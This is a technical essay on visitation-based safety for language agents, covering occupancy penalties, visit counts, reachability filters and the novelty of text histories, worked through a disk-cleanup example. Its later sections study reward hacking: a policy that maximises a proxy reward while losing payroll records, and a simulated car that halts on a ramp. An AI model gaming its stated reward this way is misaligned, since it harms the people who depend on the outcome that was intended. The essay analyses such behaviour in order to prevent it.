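# Visitation-Based Safety for Language Agents: Occupancy, Novelty and Reachability When States Are Text

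## How visitation-based safety works when states can be listed

Visitation-based safety methods restrict which situations an agent gets into, rather than judging each action by itself. Some keep the agent's pattern of visits close to that of an older, trusted agent. Others restrain it where there is little experience, or keep it away from situations that lead to harm. These methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. Their formulas are straightforward to apply when someone can list every possible situation.

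A language agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files or search the web as well as answer a user. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs. A program around the model assembles a prompt from instructions and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. The prompt grows with every pass, and when it gets too long the program replaces it with a shorter one. *ProgAgent* (2026) splits the state of such an agent into the environment state, which holds the databases, files and tools, and the history of instructions, observations and reasoning. Neither part comes as a short list, so this section first applies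 the methods to a case small enough to solve by hand.

### A four-state example

Suppose a program manages a server's disk. At each step, the server is in one of four states. In Full, the disk has no space left. In Tidy, it has space and every record is intact. In Purging, it has space, but a job that nobody can stop is about to delete the only copy of the payroll. In Lost, the payroll is gone.

The program has a choice only in Full. It can archive old files, which works half the time and otherwise leaves the disk full. It can also delete them, which leads to Tidy with probability 0.8 and to Purging with probability 0.2. Purging leads to Lost one step later, and the program never leaves Tidy or Lost. The program earns a reward of 1 at each step when the disk has free space. Lost therefore gives the same reward as Tidy, which is the kind of flaw safety methods are meant to contain.

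This is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward, and a discount factor. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so with γ = 0.9, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by 0.9 to the power t. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so once the disk is full, how it filled up doesn't affect what happens next. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the reference policy, the earlier or trusted policy to which we compare a new one, archives with probability 0.8 and deletes with probability 0.2.

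The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state, or in each state-action pair. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it for pairs as

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise. The factor (1−γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Adding the shares for all actions in state s gives the state's share, μ(s).

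Nobody has to add up the infinite series, because visits obey a conservation law. The survey by Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, states it as a flow equation, with ρ(s) the probability of starting in s:

$$\mu(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\rho(s)+\gamma\underbrace{\sum_{s',a'}}_{\text{sum over all states}}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

The program starts in Full. Under the reference policy it stays there with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so μ(Full) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × μ(Full), which gives 0.1/0.64, or 0.156. It moves from Full to Purging with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so μ(Purging) = 0.9 × 0.04 × 0.156, or 0.006. When the program leaves Purging it always enters Lost and stays there, so μ(Lost) is nine times μ(Purging), or 0.051. μ(Tidy) is the remaining 0.788. The same steps give the occupancy of a policy that always deletes.

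| State | Reference policy | Always delete | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.156 | 0.100 | 0.64 |
| Tidy | 0.788 | 0.720 | 0.91 |
| Purging | 0.006 | 0.018 | 3.2 |
| Lost | 0.051 | 0.162 | 3.2 |

Expected reward is a weighted sum over this table, which Laidlaw and colleagues write as J(π, R) = Σ μ(s,a) R(s,a), summed over all states and actions. In this example, J is the total occupancy of the three states with free space. It is 0.844 for the reference policy and 0.900 for always deleting. Dividing by 1−γ gives the ordinary discounted totals, 8.44 and 9. A learner that maximized only reward would delete every time, and would spend three times as long with the payroll gone as the reference policy does.

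### Measuring how far apart two policies are

A divergence is a number for how far one probability distribution is from another. For the occupancy μ of a new policy and the occupancy μ_ref of a reference policy, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergences are

$$D_{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{ref})=\underbrace{\sum_{s}}_{\text{all states}}\mu(s)\log\frac{\mu(s)}{\mu_{ref}(s)},\qquad \chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{ref})=\underbrace{\sum_{s}}_{\text{all states}}\mu(s)\Big(\frac{\mu(s)}{\mu_{ref}(s)}-1\Big).$$

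Both divergences are zero when the distributions agree, and both are computed from the ratio in the table's last column. Between the two policies above, KL is 0.10 and chi-squared is 0.30. The gap widens quickly for states the reference policy rarely visits. If the new policy visits a state a hundred times as often as the reference policy does, the logarithm in KL is 4.6 and the bracket in chi-squared is 99. If the reference policy had only ever archived, its occupancy of Lost would be zero and both divergences would be infinite.

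### Limits and penalties on occupancy

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s,a) to the model and puts a ceiling d on it:

$$\max_{\mu}\;\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\underbrace{\sum_{s,a}}_{\text{all states}}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

together with the flow equation for every state. If the cost is 1 in Lost and 0 elsewhere, d is the largest share of discounted time that the operator will accept with the payroll gone.

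Everything in this problem is linear in μ, so a standard linear-programming solver can handle it, with one variable for each state-action pair. The course notes *Linear programming formulation* recover the policy by dividing μ(s,a) by the sum of μ(s,·), which gives the probability of action a in state s. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman's 1999 work with the central result that a finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that is the same at every time step, though it may have to randomise. Altman's earlier paper, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, extends the theory to countably infinite lists of states. The linear program then has infinitely many variables, and the paper uses finite approximations.

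In the disk program with d at 0.01, the best policy randomises, deleting about 3.5% of the time. It earns 0.823, slightly more than the 0.818 of a policy that only archives. A fixed penalty cannot reliably produce this policy. If the penalty for each step in Lost is below about 0.505, the best policy always deletes, and above that, it never deletes. Only at exactly that value does a mix of the two do as well as either. Learning algorithms therefore often adjust the penalty, raising it while the agent breaks the limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit.

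A different penalty needs no list of bad states, only a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{ref})}$$

as a guard against reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the stated reward $\tilde R$ and badly on what its designers wanted. The sum over states now sits inside the divergence. In the disk example, always deleting gains 0.056 in reward over the reference policy and has a root chi-squared of 0.546, so any λ above roughly 0.103 removes the temptation. But the reference policy already loses the payroll now and then, and the penalty does nothing about that.

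### Limits based on visit counts

Occupancy is a property of a policy and an environment. What an engineer usually has is a log, and the simplest thing to do with a log is count:

$$N(s,a)=\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\{\underbrace{s_j=s}_{\text{same state?}},\;a_j=a\}.$$

Reinforcement learning first used visit counts mainly to encourage exploration. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a standard bonus of β/√N(s,a), which rewards the agent for taking actions it has rarely tried in a given state. The bonus uses a square root because statistical uncertainty shrinks at that rate. A safety method reverses the sign to discourage rarely tried actions.

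Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, turn the reversed idea into a rule for training a new policy from a fixed log. Wherever N(s,a) is below a threshold, the new policy must take action a with the same probability as the old policy. Elsewhere it may optimise. If the disk log records 320 archivings and 80 deletions, and the threshold is 100, the new policy still deletes 20% of the time, so the old risk remains. A variant lets the new policy take a rare action less often than the old policy did, but not more often. This variant lacks the formal guarantee, but Laroche and colleagues found it even safer in their experiments.

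The guarantee itself says that, with high probability, the new policy is at most a small amount worse than the old one. It is expensive. One of their formulas gives the count that every pair would need if no pair were to fall back on the old policy:

$$N_\wedge=\frac{8V_{max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta},$$

where ζ is the tolerated loss, δ the chance of error, V_max the largest possible total reward, and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions. For the disk program, with V_max = 10, ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 683,000 recorded visits to every pair. With a thousand states in place of four it comes to about 56 million. Laroche and colleagues accordingly treat the threshold as a setting to tune. They repeated the whole procedure, from generating a log to scoring the trained policy, 100,000 times per environment, on a five-by-five gridworld and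 on randomly generated decision processes. Their method beat its competitors both on average and in the worst runs.

### Keeping away from a failure set

No action in Purging can save the payroll records, though the state looks harmless because the records still exist and the disk has space. A method that only forbids Lost would therefore act too late, whereas reachability analysis finds states like Purging in advance.

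The designer first names a failure set, the states designated as unacceptable, and a margin function ℓ(s) that is negative inside it and positive outside, usually the distance to its edge. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a safety Bellman equation, an equation that gives each state's value in terms of its successors' values. With a minimum added for the worst outcome of chance, it reads

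$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\underbrace{\ell(s)}_{\text{distance to failure}},\;\max_a\min_{s'}V(s')\Big\},$$

where s' runs over the states to which action a can lead. An ordinary value function adds rewards up. This one keeps the worst margin along the way, under the best available actions. The states with V(s) < 0 form the backward reachable set: from these, failure can follow whatever the agent does. Strictly, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains, the "set" covers failure at exactly the end of a time horizon and the "tube" covers failure at any moment within it, and safety work needs the tube.

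Suppose ℓ is −1 in Lost and +1 elsewhere, and we apply the equation repeatedly, starting with V = ℓ. The value of Purging drops to −1 on the first pass, because its only successor is Lost. Full stays at +1, because archiving can lead only to Full or Tidy. Deleting can lead to Purging, so a safety filter would block it. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) works this way. It predicts the next state, allows the proposed action if that state's value is above a small margin, and otherwise substitutes the safest action. The failure set also includes any state where the predictor's uncertainty passes a threshold, so the filter combines reachability with novelty.

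Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. Once the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill, even though none have fallen yet.

The difficulty is computing V. Classical solvers lay a grid over the state space, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that the cost grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At a hundred grid points per dimension, ten dimensions already need 10²⁰ cells. Nakamura and colleagues, whose states are vectors of 544 numbers in one experiment, train a neural network to approximate V, and for that they use a discounted form of the equation:

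$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\{\ell(s),\,\max_a V(s')\}.$$

Discounting gives the equation a unique solution, but it also gives distant failures less weight. With the margins above and γ = 0.9, a state from which failure is certain in k steps gets the value 1 − 2 × 0.9ᵏ. This is positive from k = 7 onwards, so the state is classified as safe even though failure is certain. A filter meant to detect failures many steps ahead therefore needs γ very close to 1.

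Worst-case analysis can also be too strict, since it rules out any action that could lead to disaster, however unlikely. The alternative is to bound the probability of ever entering the failure set. For the reference policy, that probability is 0.04/0.6, or about 6.7%. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) maximises the probability of reaching a goal under such a bound, and proves that Altman's result does not carry over. A policy that can change with elapsed time can have a higher probability of reaching the goal than every policy that cannot, by a margin arbitrarily close to one.

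### Keeping other states within reach

All of this requires someone to name the failures. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a penalty for needless damage that nobody had thought to list. Their idea was to charge the agent for the options it closes off. Write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x, which in its undiscounted form is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from x to y. Earlier work had penalised an agent for making one particular state, often the starting state, unreachable. That penalty is at its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs the same as breaking one. Relative reachability averages over every state instead:

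$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}}_{\text{average over all states}}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Here s_t is the current state and s'_t is a baseline state. The agent receives its task reward minus β times this number.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the average. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, their agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they used the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, the agent took a vase off the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back, so that it broke as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues settled on the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its last step only, with an allowance for delayed effects.

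In the disk example, doing nothing in Full leaves the disk full. Full cannot be reached again from any of the other three states, so the older penalty is 1 for all of them. Relative reachability gives penalties of 0.35 for Tidy, 0.5 for Purging and 0.55 for Lost. It ranks them sensibly and penalizes Purging before any record is lost. Oddly, 0.05 of Tidy's 0.35 is for no longer being able to lose the payroll, because the average weights all states equally, including those nobody wants.

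Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties with a simple learning agent on small gridworlds. The older penalty failed with every baseline in a puzzle where the agent must push a box without trapping it in a corner. Relative reachability with the one-step baseline avoided all the bad incentives they tested for.

### What the formulas take for granted

The marked steps rest on three assumptions about states.

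A visit count is informative only if the same state recurs, and *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) points out that in large domains this rarely happens. Most counts then stay at zero, and *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that all unvisited states get the same bonus. A reversed bonus therefore marks all new states as equally suspect. Occupancy ratios have a similar problem, since they are infinite wherever the reference policy has never been.

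The method must also tell different states apart and recognise a state when it recurs. If the disk program's monitor shows only free space and an intact payroll, Tidy and Purging look the same. They are then counted as one frequently visited state that comes just before a loss 0.7% of the time, and this average hides the warning that separate counts would give. If the monitor instead included the time in each reading, every visit would look like the first.

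Finally, a state must carry everything from the past that matters for the future. Suppose deleting is dangerous only when last night's backup failed. Then Full covers two different situations, the figure of 0.2 for reaching Purging is wrong for both, and so is every quantity computed from it. Language agents meet this problem constantly, because they see command output and web pages but never the whole environment state. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines an agent's policy as a map from its history, not from a state, to action probabilities. The problem returns if the history is cut short. *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL* (2026) notes that a prompt holding only the most recent steps generally leaves out information about the hidden state. Keeping the full history preserves everything the agent has seen, but makes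 recurrence much rarer.

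## Why an agent's full text history almost never repeats

Suppose an operator tells a language agent to delete a server's old logs, meaning those from more than 30 days ago. The agent can run

`find /var/log/app -type f -mtime +30 -delete`

which removes the files last modified more than 30 days ago. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the command removes the recent logs and leaves the old ones. The agent can also write

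`find /var/log/app -type f -mtime +30 -exec rm {} +`

which ends differently but removes the same files as the first command. A useful notion of state would separate the plus from the minus, and would treat the two correct commands as equivalent. The usual notion separates all three.

### The whole history as the state

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language agent's growing prompt usually serves as its state. For coding agents, *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines the new state as s' = (s, a, o), which is the old state followed by a command and its output. The text so far can also serve as the state when each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an action. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*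 (2024) explains that the latest token alone would not be a Markov state because it carries too little of the preceding text.

The whole history is Markov by construction, since it leaves out nothing the agent has seen. Jiang and Li (2015) formalize this as a "discrete tree MDP" in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. From history h, action a leads to the longer history hao with probability P(o | h, a), where o is the next observation. They use this model when an analyst assumes nothing about which parts of the past matter.

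Full histories form a tree. Each history contains its own past, so only one path leads to it, as *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) notes. No state can recur within a run, because each is longer than the one before. Two runs share states only until their first difference. If one run checks the free space and then lists the log directory, and another does so in the opposite order, the server ends up in the same condition but the histories never match again. A different clock time in the first command's output also separates two runs permanently.

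This also breaks the reachability penalties from the disk example. An agent can never return to a shorter history, so every action counts as irreversible. Relative reachability, measured against doing nothing on the last step, gives listing a directory the same penalty as erasing it, because either action cuts the agent off from every history in which it did nothing on that step.

Two runs that have diverged can converge again when the program shortens a long prompt, because both might receive the same summary. But the summary may leave out something that matters.

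The number of branches is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 positions allow 50,000²⁰ texts, or about 10⁹⁴. *A*-Decoding* (2025) accordingly treats text generation as a random walk through an exponentially large tree. Most of those texts are gibberish that no model would write, so the raw count exaggerates the problem. Suppose instead that there are only two plausible choices at each of the 20 positions, all equally likely. That still leaves K = 2²⁰, about a million texts. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the chance that a particular one is still unseen after n draws as

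$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^n\approx e^{-n/K},$$

which is 0.999 after a thousand runs. Confidence doesn't help much either. If a model gives every token it writes a probability of 0.99, the chance that it will write the same 1,000-token passage again is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

Exact repeats do happen. All runs of a task share the opening prompt, and their first command or two may well be the same. A whole run can repeat if the model always picks its most likely token and the sandbox is reset to the same starting state, but an agent working on a live server meets neither condition.

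### Estimating the unseen share from a log

An engineer with a log of past runs can estimate how often the next run will produce a new history. The method, Good–Turing estimation, dates from 1953 and uses only the number of histories that occurred exactly once, f₁, and the number of runs, n:

$$\text{unseen mass}\approx\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

*Forking* (2026) gives the identity behind it. A history with probability p occurs exactly once in n + 1 runs with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all histories y and dividing by n + 1 gives

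$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1(n+1)]}{n+1}=\sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^n.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that a new run produces a history absent from the first n runs. Intuitively, if we pick one of the n + 1 runs at random, its history is new relative to the others exactly when it occurs only once among all n + 1.

Suppose the log-deletion agent has run 200 times, and the engineer compares the histories after the tenth command. If all 200 differ, f₁/n is 200/200, so the estimated unseen mass is 1. On this estimate, the next run's history after ten commands will match none of those in the log.

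An estimate of 1 means little from a tiny sample. After a single run the ratio is 1 whatever the agent is like, as *Forking* points out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound by McAllester and Ortiz for n independent draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true unseen mass M satisfies

$$\Big|M-\frac{f_1}{n}\Big|\le\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With δ = 0.05, this gives an unseen mass of at least 0.64 for 200 distinct histories and at least 0.95 for 10,000. The draws must be independent, so the engineer should take only one history from each run, since successive steps of the same run depend on each other.

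The method also works fairly well on real text. *Forking* used a pooled version, built from training counts alone, to predict how often held-out text would continue a short context in a new way. The predictions were somewhat too low, at 0.870 to 0.885 times the measured rate for bigram contexts and 0.857 to 0.937 times for trigram contexts.

Count-based safety methods are of little use when the unseen mass is near 1. Nearly every count is then 0 or 1, so the rule by Laroche and colleagues makes the new policy copy the old one nearly everywhere, and the new policy can hardly improve. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation from situations a machine learning system has never encountered to those with too little data. The extension makes little difference here because the mass of never-encountered situations is already near 1.

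The result depends on which texts count as the same. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to text units grouped by form, and warns that paraphrases left separate inflate the number of singletons, so its curves are upper bounds on novelty. The two correct log-deletion commands would likewise count as two singletons. An unseen mass of 1 is right for exact texts, but only an upper bound on how often the agent does something new in substance.

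### Why KL over histories reduces to the action penalty

Occupancy penalties fail in a different way. They need the ratio between two policies' occupancies, and the problem is what that ratio contains when states are histories. The ratio itself is easy to compute, even for a history that nobody has seen before.

Write the history at step t as h_t = o₀a₀o₁…a_{t−1}o_t, where o₀ is the opening prompt. Since h_t can occur only at step t and by one path, its occupancy is just its discounted probability:

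$$\mu_\pi(h_t,a_t)=(1-\gamma)\gamma^t\;\underbrace{P(o_0)\prod_{k=1}^{t}P(o_k\mid h_{k-1},a_{k-1})}_{\text{environment}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{k=0}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}_{\text{policy}}.$$

The reference policy's occupancy has the same form, with π_ref in the last product. If both policies act in the same environment, the discount and the environment terms are identical, and dividing one occupancy by the other removes them:

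$$\frac{\mu_\pi(h_t,a_t)}{\mu_{ref}(h_t,a_t)}=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_{ref}(a_k\mid h_k)}.$$

The environment's probabilities are generally unknown, so Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, use this cancellation to train agents on pairs of better and worse runs. They start from a constraint on occupancy and derive a formula that contains only action probabilities. The formula gives early actions more weight because an early choice is a factor in the occupancy of every later history.

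The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio under the new policy. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$D_{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{ref})=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_{ref}(a_k\mid h_k)}\Big].$$

At a fixed step k, take the log ratio of the new policy's action probability to the other policy's, and average it over the action the new policy takes. This gives the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities at h_k. It is an instance of the chain rule for KL. *Non-Stochastic CDF Estimation Using Threshold Queries* (2023) states that rule for a pair of variables, where the divergence for the pair equals the divergence for one variable plus the expected divergence for the other, given the first.

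It remains to count how often each step appears. Step k is in the inner sum for every t from k onwards, so its total weight is (1 − γ)(γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + …), which equals γᵏ. Hence

$$D_{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{ref})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_k)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid h_k)\big)\Big].$$

Developers who train language models on human feedback already use a penalty on action probabilities. In the form that Laidlaw and colleagues give, this penalty is the right-hand side multiplied by 1 − γ. The two penalties differ only by this constant factor, which developers can account for when they set the weight λ.

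Laidlaw and colleagues prove this equality for deterministic environments in which exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state. The derivation above also holds when tool output is random, as long as the history records that output, because the same probabilities appear in both occupancies.

The terms cancel only if both policies face the same environment, so they no longer cancel if a website changed between the reference runs and the new ones. For the divergence to be finite, the reference policy must also give some probability to everything the new policy does. Yu and colleagues observe that two policies in one environment share the same feasible trajectories, so impossible tool outputs don't make the divergence infinite. But the agent's own words can, because some sampling settings rule out unlikely tokens altogether, and the new policy may write a token that the reference policy's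 settings exclude.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy and action penalties to differ once developers train agents over many turns or with tools. Neither turns nor tools are enough if the KL divergence is computed over full histories. The occupancy has to range over states that different histories can share. In the disk example, the action penalty for always deleting, relative to the reference policy, is 0.16. The KL divergence over pairs of listed states and actions is 0.26, because it also reflects the changed shares of time in Tidy, Purging and Lost. Over full histories it is 1.61, which is just the action penalty divided by 1 − γ (here 0.1), so it doesn't reflect where the choices lead.

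Suppose the log-deletion agent's reference policy writes the plus sign with probability 0.999 and the minus sign with probability 0.001, and training raises the probability of the minus sign to 0.01. The agent is now ten times as likely to delete the wrong logs, and the KL divergence at that step is 0.014. Suppose training also changes how the agent ends the correct command, from `-delete` in 90% of cases to an even split between `-delete` and `-exec rm`. This change is harmless, but its KL divergence is 0.51, about 36 times as large.

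### Why chi-squared compounds

For independent steps, KL divergences add up, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves. Chi-squared divergences multiply. *Solving Random Quadratic Systems of Equations* (2015) gives the identity

$$1+\chi^2=\prod_{k}\big(1+\chi^2_k\big),$$

where χ²_k is the divergence at step k alone. An agent's steps depend on one another, and a chain rule in *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) covers that case. It averages the factor for the later step over what came before, with weights that depend on the squared probability ratio. If the factor is the same after every history, the result is again a plain product.

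If the factor is 1.1 per step, the product after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, while the KL divergence over the same steps is at most 100 × log 1.1, or about 9.5. A small difference between the policies is enough to produce this factor. For example, the factor is about 1.1 if the reference policy chooses evenly between two phrasings at every step and the new policy prefers one of them by 66 to 34.

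Discounting keeps this finite only when 1.1 × γ is below 1, because the occupancy as a whole sums each step's product with weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. The chi-squared divergence is 10 with γ = 0.9, but with γ = 0.99 it grows without limit as runs get longer.

For chi-squared, unlike KL, an occupancy penalty over histories differs from the action penalty. The difference isn't obviously useful, because over full histories a long run of harmless changes in wording can raise chi-squared as much as one visit to a dangerous state that the reference policy rarely enters.

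Compounding also makes it hard to predict a new policy's reward from an old policy's logged runs. Importance sampling, a standard method for this, weights each run by the product of action ratios derived above. The weights should average 1, and their variance under the old policy is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' runs. At a variance of 13,800, an engineer would need about 1.4 million runs to bring the standard error of the average weight down to 0.1.

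Jiang and Li observe that this variance easily grows exponentially with the length of a run. Their estimator reduces the part due to the agent's choices by adding a prediction of future reward. But they prove that in a tree, the variance of every unbiased estimator has a lower bound in which the squared product of ratios multiplies the uncertainty from the environment's responses. They note that the problem becomes easier if different histories of the same length can count as one state. That requires a rule for which differences to ignore.

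### The history, the server and what the agent can't see

The history and the environment state, here the condition of the server, can come apart in both directions.

When `find` deletes files successfully, it prints nothing, so the agent reads the same empty output after the plus command and the minus command. The two histories differ by one character, but one server has lost its old logs and the other its recent ones. By contrast, the two correct commands produce visibly different histories but leave the same files on the disk.

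The same history can also occur in different environment states. Suppose the agent runs the minus command by mistake on two servers, and every character it has read and written is the same on both. Last night's backup succeeded on the first server but failed on the second, so an operator can restore the recent logs only on the first.

Chittepu and colleagues note that when an agent sees only part of its environment, the full history is always a valid "information state", meaning that it contains everything the agent could use to predict what comes next. But the history need not reveal the server's condition. If backups fail on 5% of servers with this history, then P(o | h, a) correctly gives a restore command a 5% chance of failing. That figure is an average over servers, and any particular server either has the backup or doesn't.

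The agent can reduce this uncertainty by running a command that checks the backup. The command adds an observation to the history, which splits the single branch in two, one for each answer. Without that check, a safety method that works only from histories can at best give a probability that the deletion has put the system in a failure set defined as "recent logs gone and no backup".

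## Penalising departures from the states a reference policy visits

In the disk example, the stated reward is one point for each step with free space. Always deleting earns more of it but triples the time spent with the payroll gone. The reward makes some sense under the reference policy, because a disk with free space usually has its records intact as well. When training makes the program delete more often, free space becomes a less reliable sign that the records are intact.

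Laidlaw and colleagues think reward hacking generally happens when designers choose a reward that tracks what they want in the situations they have in mind, and training then takes the agent into other situations. Their remedy is the occupancy penalty from the disk example, and they prove a guarantee for it.

### A correlation that breaks under training

Let R be the true reward, which the agent never sees, and R̃ the stated reward, or proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation between them over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits:

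$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{ref}}\Big[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{ref},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{ref},R)}{\sigma_R}\Big].$$

J and σ are the average and standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. If r is positive, R̃ is an "r-correlated proxy". The average covers only what the reference policy visits, so the two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere.

Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition excludes proxies that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. It also makes the reference policy's true reward the threshold, so a mediocre policy that still exceeds it isn't hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an earlier definition counted a proxy as safe only if it was a rescaled copy of the true reward, which hardly any real proxy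 is.

One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When they trained the cars on speed alone, a car on the on-ramp stopped for good. Traffic on the highway sped up because no cars were merging, but the drivers behind the stopped car never finished their commutes.

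For the disk program, suppose the true reward is 1 when there is free space and the payroll still exists, and 0 otherwise. Under the reference policy, the true and stated rewards have a correlation of 0.84. Always deleting lowers the true reward from 0.793 to 0.738, so this policy counts as reward hacking.

### A lower bound on the true reward

The main result of Laidlaw and colleagues, their Theorem 5.1, limits how far the true reward can fall:

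$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{ref},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\underbrace{\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{ref},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}}_{\text{gain in proxy reward}}-\underbrace{\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{ref})}}_{\text{cost of visiting other states}}\Big).$$

The left side is the change in true reward from the reference policy to the new policy π, in standard deviations. The first term on the right is the change in proxy reward, which a developer can measure. The second term grows with the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancies. It disappears when r is 1, because a perfectly correlated proxy stays reliable. The theorem requires that the new policy visit only pairs that the reference policy also visits.

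To prove the theorem, we shift and scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call the results Z̃ and Z. Then Z̃ − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that moving from one occupancy to another changes the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and the chi-squared divergence. Applying this to Z̃ − rZ and rearranging gives the theorem.

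For always deleting, the theorem allows the true reward to fall by at most 0.067. It actually falls by 0.055, so in this case the bound is fairly tight. (Both rewards here depend only on the state, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that state occupancies are then enough.)

Dropping the constants from the right side leaves the penalised objective from the disk example, now with a specific weight:

$$\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

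For the disk program, λ is 0.196, well above the 0.103 needed to remove the incentive to delete. But at λ = 0.196, the reference policy maximises the penalised objective. If the program only archived, the true reward would rise to 0.818 but the proxy reward would fall, so the penalised objective does not favour that change.

Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They construct cases in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards but no policy brings the bound above zero. For every r, they also construct cases in which maximising the bound yields the best possible policy. They prove that the bound can never exceed (1 − √(1−r²))/r times the square root of chi-squared. This ceiling shrinks as r falls, so a weaker correlation does not help, despite the factor 1/r in the bound. A more basic difficulty in practice is that r depends on the true reward, so a developer has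 to guess r.

### Why a penalty on actions gives no such bound

Suppose an agent is in a good state that it can leave but never re-enter. The reference policy leaves with probability 1% per step and a new policy with probability 2%. The two policies look almost the same at each step, but with γ = 0.99, the new policy's share of time in the good state is a third lower.

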